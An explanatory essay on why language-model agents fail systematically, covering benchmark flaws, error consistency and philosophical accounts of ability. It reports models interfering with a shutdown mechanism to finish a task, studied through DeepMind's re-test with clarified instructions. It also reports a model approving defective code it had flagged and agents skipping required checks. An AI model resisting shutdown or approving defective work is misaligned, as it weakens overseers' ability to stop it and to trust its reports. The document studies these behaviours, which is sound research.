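# Capability, preference or learned tendency: what a language model's systematic failures reveal

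## Agents, benchmarks and the question a repeated failure raises

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how text continues. Developers increasingly run such models as agents. The model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and picks another, until it stops or the software around it ends the attempt. One complete attempt at a task is called a run. Agents fail often. Some errors vary from run to run, while others recur in the same form, and researchers want to know what causes these systematic failures. The model may be unable to do what the task requires. It may be able to do it but favour another outcome. Or training may have left it with a pattern of behaviour that it follows at a certain point whether or not doing so achieves anything. A repair that works for one of these causes can be useless for another, and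 each cause leads to different expectations about how the agent will handle new tasks.

### How a language model becomes an agent

Researchers build language models by deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes how data passes through layers of simple connected units, and how an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights, when the model makes mistakes in training. Nobody writes the trained model's rules by hand, so there is no line of code to consult when it misbehaves.

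Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. This produces a base model, which has broad information but isn't specialised for any particular task. Post-training then prepares it for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on selected examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on people's judgements or automatic tests of whether a mathematical answer is right or a program works. These rewards can shape habits that nobody intended. For example, if hurried and careful work receive the same reward, that reward doesn't encourage the model to be careful.

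Developers have also trained many recent models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, takes extra computation but helps the model break a hard problem into smaller steps.

A model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called scaffolding or a harness, that reads the model's output, uses tools to carry out the actions requested in it, and returns the results to the model. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) analysed 900 agent runs. Each agent had 29 tools for tasks such as reading files, running Python code and searching the web. It could use one tool per round and had to finish within 20 rounds.

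At every step the model receives one long text, which must fit in its context window, the most text it can take in at once. The text contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the tools, the user's request, and a record of what the agent has done so far. The user's message is only a small part of this text, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for its more advanced models. Because the record of the run is part of the input, an agent's earlier actions help to determine its next one.

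Suppose a company uses an agent to prepare its monthly sales report. In the system prompt, the company tells the agent to add up the sales in a spreadsheet, check the totals against the company's ledger, and then submit the report. The agent has a tool for reading the ledger and another for submitting. In every run, it adds up the sales, puts the totals in a table, and submits the report without first opening the ledger.

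### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, each task has defined inputs and success criteria, and a grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, scores each run. The transcript is the complete record of the run's outputs, tool calls and results, and the outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. The two can differ, as when a booking agent reports that a flight is booked but the database holds no reservation. A score always measures the model and its harness together.

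Suppose a grader compares the sales agent's totals with the correct ones and passes 70 of 100 reports. The score does not show that the agent skipped the check in every run, including the 70 that passed. An agent that opens the ledger every time but sometimes misreads a row could also score 70%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The paper proposes a separate measure of consistency, which is calculated by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging the results over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half has a consistency of 1, while an agent that succeeds in half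 of its runs on every task has a consistency of 0, although both have an accuracy of 50%.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used public records of 22 models attempting 108 tool-use tasks three times each. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time, and 22.5% had mixed results. Lee reasons that a model that cannot solve a task should fail consistently, and takes the mixed results as a sign that many failures have a cause other than lack of capability. But consistent failure does not show that a model lacks the capability. If the grader required the ledger check, the sales agent would fail every time whether or not it could read a ledger.

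### Three explanations for an early submission

The agent may be unable to check the spreadsheet against the ledger, even if it tries. For example, it may fail to match the ledger's account codes with the spreadsheet's region names. In that case, stricter instructions would not help, and the agent would need a stronger model, training on this sort of comparison, or a tool that lines up the two files.

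The agent may instead be able to check the ledger but prefer to finish early, perhaps because its training rewarded short runs. It then submits early as a way to end the run sooner. The developers have to train that preference away or make sure that skipping the check no longer shortens the run, for instance by having the submission tool return any report that lacks a ledger check. The agent wouldn't use a tool for lining up files. A more capable agent might even do worse, since it would have more ways to cut a run short.

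Another possibility is that the agent has learned to stop at this point. If a finished table came directly before the submission in thousands of its training examples, the table would now trigger the submission regardless of the result. If the tool sent the report back, the agent might well produce the same table and submit again. Training examples in which a check follows the table would be a better remedy, and a harness that inserts a reminder between the table and the next action might be too.

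The explanations also part ways over new tasks:

| New task | The agent cannot check | It favours finishing early | It has learned to stop at the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ledger uses the same region names as the spreadsheet | Checks, then submits | Submits unchecked | Submits unchecked |
| The tool sends back unchecked reports, and the system prompt explains that checking first is quicker | Submits without a sound check | Checks, then submits | Submits unchecked |
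| The report is a paragraph of prose, with no table | Submits without a sound check | Submits unchecked | May check |

These forecasts assume that the failure has only one cause. A real agent could be poor at comparing files and also favour short runs, and its behaviour would then not match any single column.

There is some evidence that agents often skip steps they can perform. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, put 12 models through 73 tasks three times each. For each required step omitted in a failed run, it checked whether the same model performed that step in at least one of its other two runs on the task. The share of omitted steps for which this was true ranged from 44.4% to 89.2% across models and was above half for 10 of them. Complete inability is an unlikely explanation for those omissions. But the measure can't show whether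 an agent is able to perform a step that it omits in every run.

Engineers at Anthropic saw a failure similar to early submission while building a harness for long coding jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, tended to finish its work prematurely as it neared its own estimate of its context window's limit, which the engineers called "context anxiety". Summarising the older part of the record was not enough to stop this. Clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with handover notes worked, and a later model, Opus 4.5, largely stopped finishing early even without a fresh start. The name "context anxiety" suggests a motive, but the fix could have worked for several reasons. A fresh window removes whatever cue triggered the early finish, as well as any reason to hurry. It also helps a model that loses coherence as its window fills, a problem the engineers had observed too.

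In a second observation from the same project, Claude was working as a tester and found real defects in an application, but then talked itself into approving the work. This bears more directly on ability, because it shows that the model could notice the defects, whatever led it to approve the work.

### Which failures recur across benchmarks

In July 2026 Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, drew together 27 benchmark, taxonomy and audit papers published since 2023, covering 19 benchmarks. They listed over sixty categories of error that those papers name and merged them into six clusters:

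- Tool invocation and parameter errors: agents call functions that do not exist, repeat calls, or supply wrong values. When a request lacks a required value, models tend to invent a plausible one instead of asking.
- Planning and constraint-satisfaction failures, where a plan meets most requirements singly and fails to meet them together. GPT-4 produced an acceptable itinerary for only 0.6% of one benchmark's travel-planning tasks; later systems with external verifiers reached about 65%.
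- Long-horizon degradation. Web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks fell below 10% when the same tasks sat inside a longer history, mostly because they lost track of the objective and went round in unproductive loops.
- Coordination failures among several agents, such as unclear roles and information that one agent never passes on.
- Safety and security failures, in which an agent acts harmfully on an ambiguous instruction or obeys malicious text planted in a document it reads.
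- Measurement validity problems, which are defects of the benchmarks themselves, for instance tests that accept wrong solutions.

The synthesis is a narrative review without a pre-registered protocol, and its authors acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently. Many of its figures come from models that developers have since replaced, so it is a better guide to the kinds of failure that occur than to their current rates. Rates also depend heavily on the source. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares failures in the research literature with failures on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the share in its "actuation" category is 48.1 percentage points higher on GitHub. The data cannot show whether this gap comes from reporting habits or from real differences in frequency.

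Albayaydh and colleagues drew their clusters to match stages in an agent's work, from choosing a tool to the final measurement. The clusters sort failures by form and do not identify their cause. The sales agent's early submission could be classed under tool use, as a missing call, or under planning, as a neglected requirement. Narrower labels have the same limit. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines "premature termination" as stopping before the required end conditions are met. The formal version of the definition refers only to the agent's last output and those conditions, so it covers both an agent that could not meet the conditions and one that preferred to finish early.

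Counting failures does not establish whether they come from limited capability or from habit. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) audits research agents and finds 12,712 instances of 45 failure patterns, concentrated in the stage where agents verify their own work, which is also where the sales agent goes wrong. The paper attributes differences in how often the systems fabricate material to differences in capability, but systems of equal capability with different habits could also produce different counts.

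Two studies from November 2026 examine failures in more detail than the labels do. One of them, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to trace 95 failed runs back to the point where the error entered. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The tracing shows where and when each error entered, but why the agents didn't act on the evidence remains unknown.

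In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from a case like the sales report, where a file may be missing because the computation was hard or because the agent stopped before saving. The two causes need different fixes. Their system proposes a cause for a failed run, then builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, the data or the file format. If it has tested at least three such tasks and the error returns in at least two thirds of them, it classes the error as agent behaviour rather than a difficulty of one task. From 22 combinations of model and harness, they collected 1,244 failures and derived 536 descriptions, some as specific as planning a required call and never issuing it. For the sales agent, the method could show that early submission carries over to payroll or stock reports, but an agent that cannot compare two files would fail on those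 too, so a recurring error does not by itself show which cause is responsible.

Albayaydh and colleagues nonetheless offer their clusters to practitioners as a rough diagnostic checklist. They suggest improving tool descriptions when parameters are malformed, and improving context management when failures appear only in long tasks. These are sensible places to start, but each assumes a particular cause. If a developer classified the early submission as a tool-use failure and supplied a better ledger tool, this would fix an agent that had been unable to check, but not one that had learned to submit after the table.

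## Failures caused by the test, the instructions or chance

All three explanations for the early submission place the cause inside the model, but it may lie elsewhere. A grader can mark correct work as wrong, instructions can contain incompatible requirements, and a random choice early in a run can lead the agent to fail. Faulty graders and unclear instructions are especially easy to mistake for a fault in the model because they stay the same from run to run and so cause the same kind of failure repeatedly.

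### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from public Python projects. The agent reads a description of a problem and changes the code. Hidden tests check that the change works and doesn't break the rest of the program. Most leading developers reported scores on it until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped and advised others to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

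The auditors examined the 138 problems that one OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a specific implementation that the description did not specify. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that gave the function another name failed with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description did not request. One problem's description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three because the original programmers had fixed all three together. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

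The 59.4% applies to the problems that o3 kept failing and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Anyone who collects a model's most persistent failures selects problems the same way, and will gather broken tasks along with hard ones.

Successes on a faulty test can mislead too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes in its chain of thought. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. When one model passes such a task and another fails, it may be because they were trained on different data.

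OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human supervision classed 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers classed 249 as broken. Some of the faults let incomplete work pass, rather than failing correct work, because the tests covered too little.

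A developer can check the sales agent's grader for this kind of fault by giving it a correct report that a person has prepared in a different layout. If the grader fails that report, the agent's failures may not be evidence of any fault in the agent.

### Instructions that can be read two ways

Even a sound grader judges an agent against one reading of its instructions. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This could mean the models preferred to stay switched on. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* recreated the situation, mainly with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, to see whether the instructions could explain the behaviour.

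The model had to work through a series of maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. A model that complied would never hand in its answers. The researchers varied the instructions and the timing, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
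| Instructions mention a possible shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions add that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted a run towards the 7% only if the model immediately requested the next problem. The other 93% of runs did not necessarily involve sabotage, because even an attempt to submit the answers early counted as non-compliance. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time under the clarified instructions and when the shutdown came after the task.

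Gemini's chain of thought fits a conflict between instructions. In every run where it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge.

The version with the late shutdown is the most informative because it removes the conflict without making the instructions more emphatic. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist, and Gemini never did. The clarified versions are weaker evidence, since a firm instruction could outweigh a mild preference. Google DeepMind accepts that its results don't rule out such a preference.

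Palisade published a follow-up while Google DeepMind was preparing its write-up. By Google DeepMind's account, Palisade found that clearer instructions did not completely remove the resistance. Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's wording in its own environment, where it worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording. The exact wording evidently matters a good deal, so a model that complies fully with one clear instruction may not comply fully with another.

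Readers of the study raised two objections. One was that the instructions with the advance warning were hardly ambiguous, because a student told to let someone take their pen during a quiz would not hide it. The other was that the model may reason that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, and act on this unless an explicit instruction forbids it. In that case, adding a sentence about shutdown would fix this one behaviour, but the same reasoning could still cause trouble elsewhere. A reply in the discussion distinguished resistance that protects the current task from a drive for self-preservation that persists across tasks. The experiment is evidence against the general drive, at least as an explanation of this case. It does not show that the behaviour was aimless or harmless, because protecting an assigned task is a way of pursuing a goal.

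The sales agent could face a similar conflict if the system prompt told it to check the ledger and the user asked for the report immediately. To test for this, the developers could state that the check comes first even if the report is late. If the agent still skipped the check, the conflict probably wasn't the cause. If it started checking the ledger, the conflict probably contributed, although the firmer instruction might also have overridden a weak preference or a habit.

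*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that clarifying tasks improves both performance and reliability, but that agents can still behave inconsistently from run to run when a task is well specified. It suggests that agents choose different plans in different runs, and that some plans are more reliable than others.

### Telling scattered errors from repeated ones

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs with the same starting point can diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores varied even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make the software always pick the most likely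 token. A gap of two or three points between two agents may therefore be due to chance.

Repeated runs make it possible to split a model's error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. For a question with fixed options, let y be a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for each of the others. Let f be the same kind of list for the answer given in one run, and let m be the average of f over all runs. Then:

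average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − m‖² + average of ‖f − m‖²

The double bars with the square mean "square each entry and add them up". The left side is the total error, and the two terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance.

Suppose two agents must each name the region whose sales total does not match the ledger. The correct answer is North, and each agent tries ten times.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
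|---|---|---|
| Answers | North 4, South 6 | North 4, South 2, East 2, West 2 |
| Average answer (North, South, East, West) | 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Squared bias | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Total error | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Variance as a share of error | 40% | 60% |

Both agents fail in six runs out of ten. But if the developers took each agent's most common answer, agent B would be right and agent A would still be wrong. Agent A also makes one particular mistake that needs explaining. It may, for example, be misreading the entries for South.

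Pass-or-fail scores don't show this difference. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its total error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). Variance's share of the total error is therefore p, which is just the pass rate, so it would be 40% for both agents. To detect a repeated error, researchers have to record what the agent did as well as whether it passed.

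### How the mix changes with length, difficulty and size

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, applied this kind of decomposition to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. It defines "incoherence" as variance's share of total error, so 0 means that a model's errors are fully consistent and 1 means that they all come from inconsistency between runs. The researchers tested the models on two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA for graduate-level science and MMLU for general knowledge), on SWE-bench Verified, and on questions about a model's attitudes to matters such as its own survival. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they mainly measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, but using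 squared differences gave similar results.

Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions on SWE-bench, across the tasks and models for which the researchers measured it. Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at that question's median length. The longer half was much more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

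The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. They also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Averaging several answers cut variance in proportion to the number averaged and left bias unchanged.

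Hägele and colleagues associate bias with consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM objects that bias can also come from lack of ability, as it does in the small imitation models. This objection is correct and matters for the sales agent, because any of the three explanations for its early submission could produce high bias. RobertM adds that a model whose errors were tiny but came almost entirely from variance would count as highly incoherent, even though it almost always did what it aimed to do. A reply from the paper's side agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

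The link with reasoning length also has a rival explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that long arguments may plausibly support more of a question's options than short ones can. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering, and the correlation would reveal little about the models.

Several studies from 2026 found that errors often repeat. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required them to search for and combine facts. Mehta called a question consistent if the ten runs contained at most two different sequences of actions. Consistently wrong cases made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors, but only 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, compared with 5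 to 17 points in earlier work on models that answered without taking actions. Mehta attributes the repeated errors to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a wrong course. However, some of these errors were grading mistakes. Among the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistently wrong cases were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul".

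*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) compares models' wrong answers across runs. Models that can interpret images had to follow tangled paths and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 41.7% to 74.3% of the time, depending on the model. Independent guesses would almost never match that often, because there are so many possible sequences.

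The evidence from *MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, is weaker. It presents each question with two different sets of documents. Depending on the model, an agent was between 3.0 and 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong when it had got the first wrong as when it had got the first right. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than random variation. But random errors alone can produce ratios this large if some questions are harder than others. Suppose an agent has no false beliefs but fails at random half the time on a tenth of the questions and 1% of the time on the rest. It would be about 12 times as likely to get one version wrong when it got the other wrong as when it got the other right.

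These findings are compatible with *The Hot Mess of AI* by Hägele and colleagues, which found that errors were more consistent in shorter runs. Mehta's agents took only four or five steps on average. The balance between repeated and scattered errors depends on the model and the task, so it has to be measured for each case.

### Comparing a model's successes with its own failures

Lee looks for the source of unreliability by taking the 515 model-task pairs with mixed results and comparing the model's successful and failed runs within each pair, so differences in overall ability or task difficulty cannot explain the result. For each task, Lee lists the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by other model families and calls this list the canonical path. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with the list, divided by the number of distinct tools in the two combined.

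Across the 488 pairs with enough data, adherence on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size is associated with a 5.3-percentage-point higher chance of success. The gap was indistinguishable from zero during the first half of the run and became clear only near the end. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee concludes that random choices cause agents to drift gradually off the path, and that this drift causes them to fail.

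The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that, on tasks where a model sometimes succeeds, its successful runs tend to use more typical tools than its failed ones. It is much less certain whether the unusual tools caused the failures. We would expect the gap to open late if agents try other tools because they are already in trouble.

Part of the gap may also come from how Lee defines adherence. In Lee's example, the agent had to fetch some data and write a file. The successful run wrote the file and called a tool to declare the task done. The failed run made the same first four calls, then made 34 more fetching and searching calls and never wrote the file. The canonical list includes both the file-writing tool and the tool that declares the task done. Leaving them out lowered the failed run's adherence, but not writing the file was also what made the run a failure.

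Lee's causal argument assumes that the randomness in each run is unrelated to whether the run would succeed. Even if that is true, the randomness affects everything the agent does, including how it interprets a document or fills in a search query. One early misreading could lead both to odd tool choices and to failure, and Lee's measure would miss it because it records only the names of tools. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could be responsible, and proposes, but has not run, an experiment that would steer some drifting runs back to the canonical path and leave others alone. Lee also calculated that restarting the least adherent runs would raise their success rate by 8.8 points, assuming that restarted runs would become as adherent as successful ones.

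Three runs per task are also too few to distinguish constant failure from chance. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail all three runs 51% of the time. Some of the pairs that failed every time could therefore have succeeded at least once with more attempts.

Lee's method would not detect the sales agent's missing ledger check, because the agent skips the check in successful runs as well as failed ones. Counting how often the agent skips the check works better. An agent that opened the ledger in even one run out of twenty, on average, would have less than a 1% chance of skipping it in 100 runs in a row.

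## What it means for a model to be capable of a task

The sales agent may be able to check the ledger even if it skips the check in every run. People don't do many of the things they are able to do, and philosophers have long argued over what makes a claim of ability true. Their best-known proposal explains ability in terms of trying, and researchers have since used it to evaluate language models.

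### Ability as success on trying

On one simple theory, a person can do something if their nature and circumstances leave it possible. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, object that this theory counts too much as ability. Susie, a small child, hardly ever hits a dartboard. A bullseye on her next throw is possible, yet it isn't clearly true that she is able to hit one. Requiring the action to be likely as well would rule out things people are able to do. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, describes a professor in the middle of a talk who is able to take off her shoes and leave the room, although she almost certainly won't. Similarly, an agent that rarely opens the ledger may still be able to open it.

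A theory that goes back to David Hume handles both cases:

*S can do X if, and only if, S would do X on trying to.*

The professor would succeed if she tried to leave, but nobody can say that Susie would hit the bullseye if she tried. G. E. Moore's 1912 version of the analysis used "choose" instead of "try", as Kittle (2023) recounts in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*. Critics pointed out that people do some things without first choosing to, and "try" became the preferred verb.

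In the 1960s Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm raised an objection that many philosophers took to be fatal. In Lehrer's example, someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy. Larry has such a pathological aversion to red candy that he can't even try to take a piece. If he did try, he would succeed, so the analysis implies that he can take one. But he can take one only by trying, which he can't do, so it seems that he can't take one.

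The analysis also denies abilities that people have. A skilled golfer who tries an easy shot and misses was still able to make it. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tries to, he will concentrate on his breathing and disturb it.

Mandelkern and colleagues therefore amend the analysis. In their version, S can do X if there is some "practically available" action A such that S would do X if S tried to do A. A may be X itself or something else. David will breathe normally if he tries to work on a paper, and the golfer would have made his shot if he had aimed to the right of a certain tree. Roughly, an action is practically available if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing X or of not doing X. Taking a candy is not a reasonable choice for someone with Larry's phobia, so the amended analysis no longer implies that he can take one.

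Availability also depends on knowledge. Lizzie faces 100 buttons and doesn't know which one wins a prize. She can press any of them, but it isn't clearly true that she can win. A bystander who knows the winning button could still say, "She can win; she just has to press the seventh." Mandelkern and colleagues accept both ways of speaking, one relative to what Lizzie knows and the other relative to all the facts. An agent whose tool list includes a ledger reader with a meaningless name is in much the same position.

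Kittle argues that the amendment fails because Larry might not know that he has a phobia. He could then reasonably decide in favour of taking a candy and still be unable to try, and the amended analysis would wrongly count him as able. Kittle's deeper objection is that the analysis is circular, because in theories of this kind trying to do something simply is acting, so whether Larry can try is the question the theory was meant to answer. An availability condition that leaves out what it takes to be able to try still faces cases like Larry's, while one that includes it is already a theory of ability and makes the conditional redundant. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, likewise argue that the recent conditional theories take the ability to perform basic actions for granted.

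These criticisms are strong against the conditional as a complete definition of ability, which Mandelkern and colleagues say they are not offering. They are weaker against it as a guide to testing. A swimming teacher can learn whether a pupil can swim by watching the pupil try, without a theory of what makes trying possible, but learns nothing from a pupil who never tries.

### General and specific ability

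Claims of ability also depend on conditions, which are often unstated. Kittle discusses Ben, an excellent swimmer who can't save a drowning child because he is tied to a chair. Ben has the general ability to swim but lacks the specific ability to swim then. Mandelkern and colleagues define having a general ability as having the specific ability in a suitable proportion of normal situations.

Kittle doubts that appealing to "normal" conditions is enough. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Each can memorise a pack, but no single set of normal conditions fits them both. Kittle concludes that the speaker's intentions help to determine which conditions matter. When evaluating a model, it is safer to write the conditions down. For example, the sales agent may be able to compare two files in general,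 but not while the ledger's server is down.

### Competence, performance and fair comparison

Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Noam Chomsky introduced the terms in linguistics in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who knows the right form but says "swimmed" by accident. An English speaker who has never learned Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the competence to understand a Mandarin sentence.

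Changing the test can reveal whether a failure comes from a missing competence or from something that hides it. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but they stare longer at puppet shows in which unsupported objects float than at ones in which objects rest on a surface. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Other changes confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

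Firestone recommends the same care with machines. Some image classifiers confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These labels look absurd to a person, but the classifiers had to pick from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the classifiers' labels, the people agreed with the machines more often than they would have by chance.

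Anthropomorphism is the mistake of crediting a model with a human ability because its output looks like a person's. The opposite mistake, anthropocentric bias, is to deny that a model has an ability because it fails where a person would succeed, even if something incidental to the ability caused the failure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) says that models can be right for the wrong reasons and also "wrong for the wrong reasons". *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a related bias, "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. In grammar tests, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), this could mean expecting near-perfect accuracy from a model while ignoring the mistakes that people make.

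A model's defenders could use this distinction to excuse any failure by blaming it on some unnamed obstacle. Nim's case suggests that anyone who uses the distinction should name the obstacle, remove it, and check whether the model then succeeds.

### Harding and Sharadin's analysis of model ability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, bring these ideas together in an account of what models can do. Their reasoning rests on five premises:

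1. A claim that a model can do X needs a definition of doing X. Evaluators must specify a range of problems, or queries, and what counts as success on each. For addition, a query is a pair of numbers and success is giving their sum.
2. The model is separate from the conditions of the test. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and weights. The software that splits text into tokens, the method of choosing each output token, the prompt and the rest of the scaffolding are all background conditions.
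3. Ability requires reliable success. A program that picks every token at random could produce any correct answer by luck, but it can't add.
4. Failure under one set of conditions does not rule out the ability, because the same weights may succeed with another prompt or another way of choosing tokens.
5. Coincidental success is not evidence of ability. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer 57 is correct, but the model has only followed an instruction.

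They arrive at this definition, here in slightly plainer words:

*A model can do X if, and only if, there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across the queries for X: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds in doing X.*

"Directed at doing X" corresponds to trying to do X, though Harding and Sharadin use "try" for convenience and do not assume that models have intentions. They propose a behavioural test. The output must change when evaluators alter the input in ways that matter to X, and stay the same when the alterations don't matter. If a model is adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The model told to output 57 would still output 57 after the change to 24, so it was not trying to add. A model can pass the test even if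 its answers are wrong, because it can try to add without succeeding.

BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises, but it did so largely by using simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer.

To apply the definition, evaluators run many queries under several sets of conditions and discard every output that fails a test for trying, which they have chosen in advance. If the model succeeds reliably on what remains, under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. Some invented figures for the sales agent show how this differs from an ordinary score:

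| Conditions | Runs | Attempts to compare the files | Correct comparisons | Success over all runs | Success when trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 100 | 10 | 9 | 9% | 90% |
| Ledger already open beside the spreadsheet | 100 | 80 | 72 | 72% | 90% |

Opening the ledger for the agent makes it try more often, but it succeeds in the same share of its attempts. The 90% in the top row is much weaker evidence, though, because it rests on only ten attempts, which the agent may have made only on the easiest reports. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. They set no universal threshold for reliability, and they note that a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, may be a concern even if the model shows it in only one situation.

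Evaluators hold different conditions fixed depending on the claim they are testing. To test for a general ability, they fix only the model's architecture and weights and look for the conditions under which it performs best. To test for an ability in a particular deployment, they also fix everything that users can't change, which in a public chat application usually leaves only the prompt to vary. A perfect filter on harmful outputs would therefore remove the deployed system's ability to produce hate speech, but not the model's general ability to produce it.

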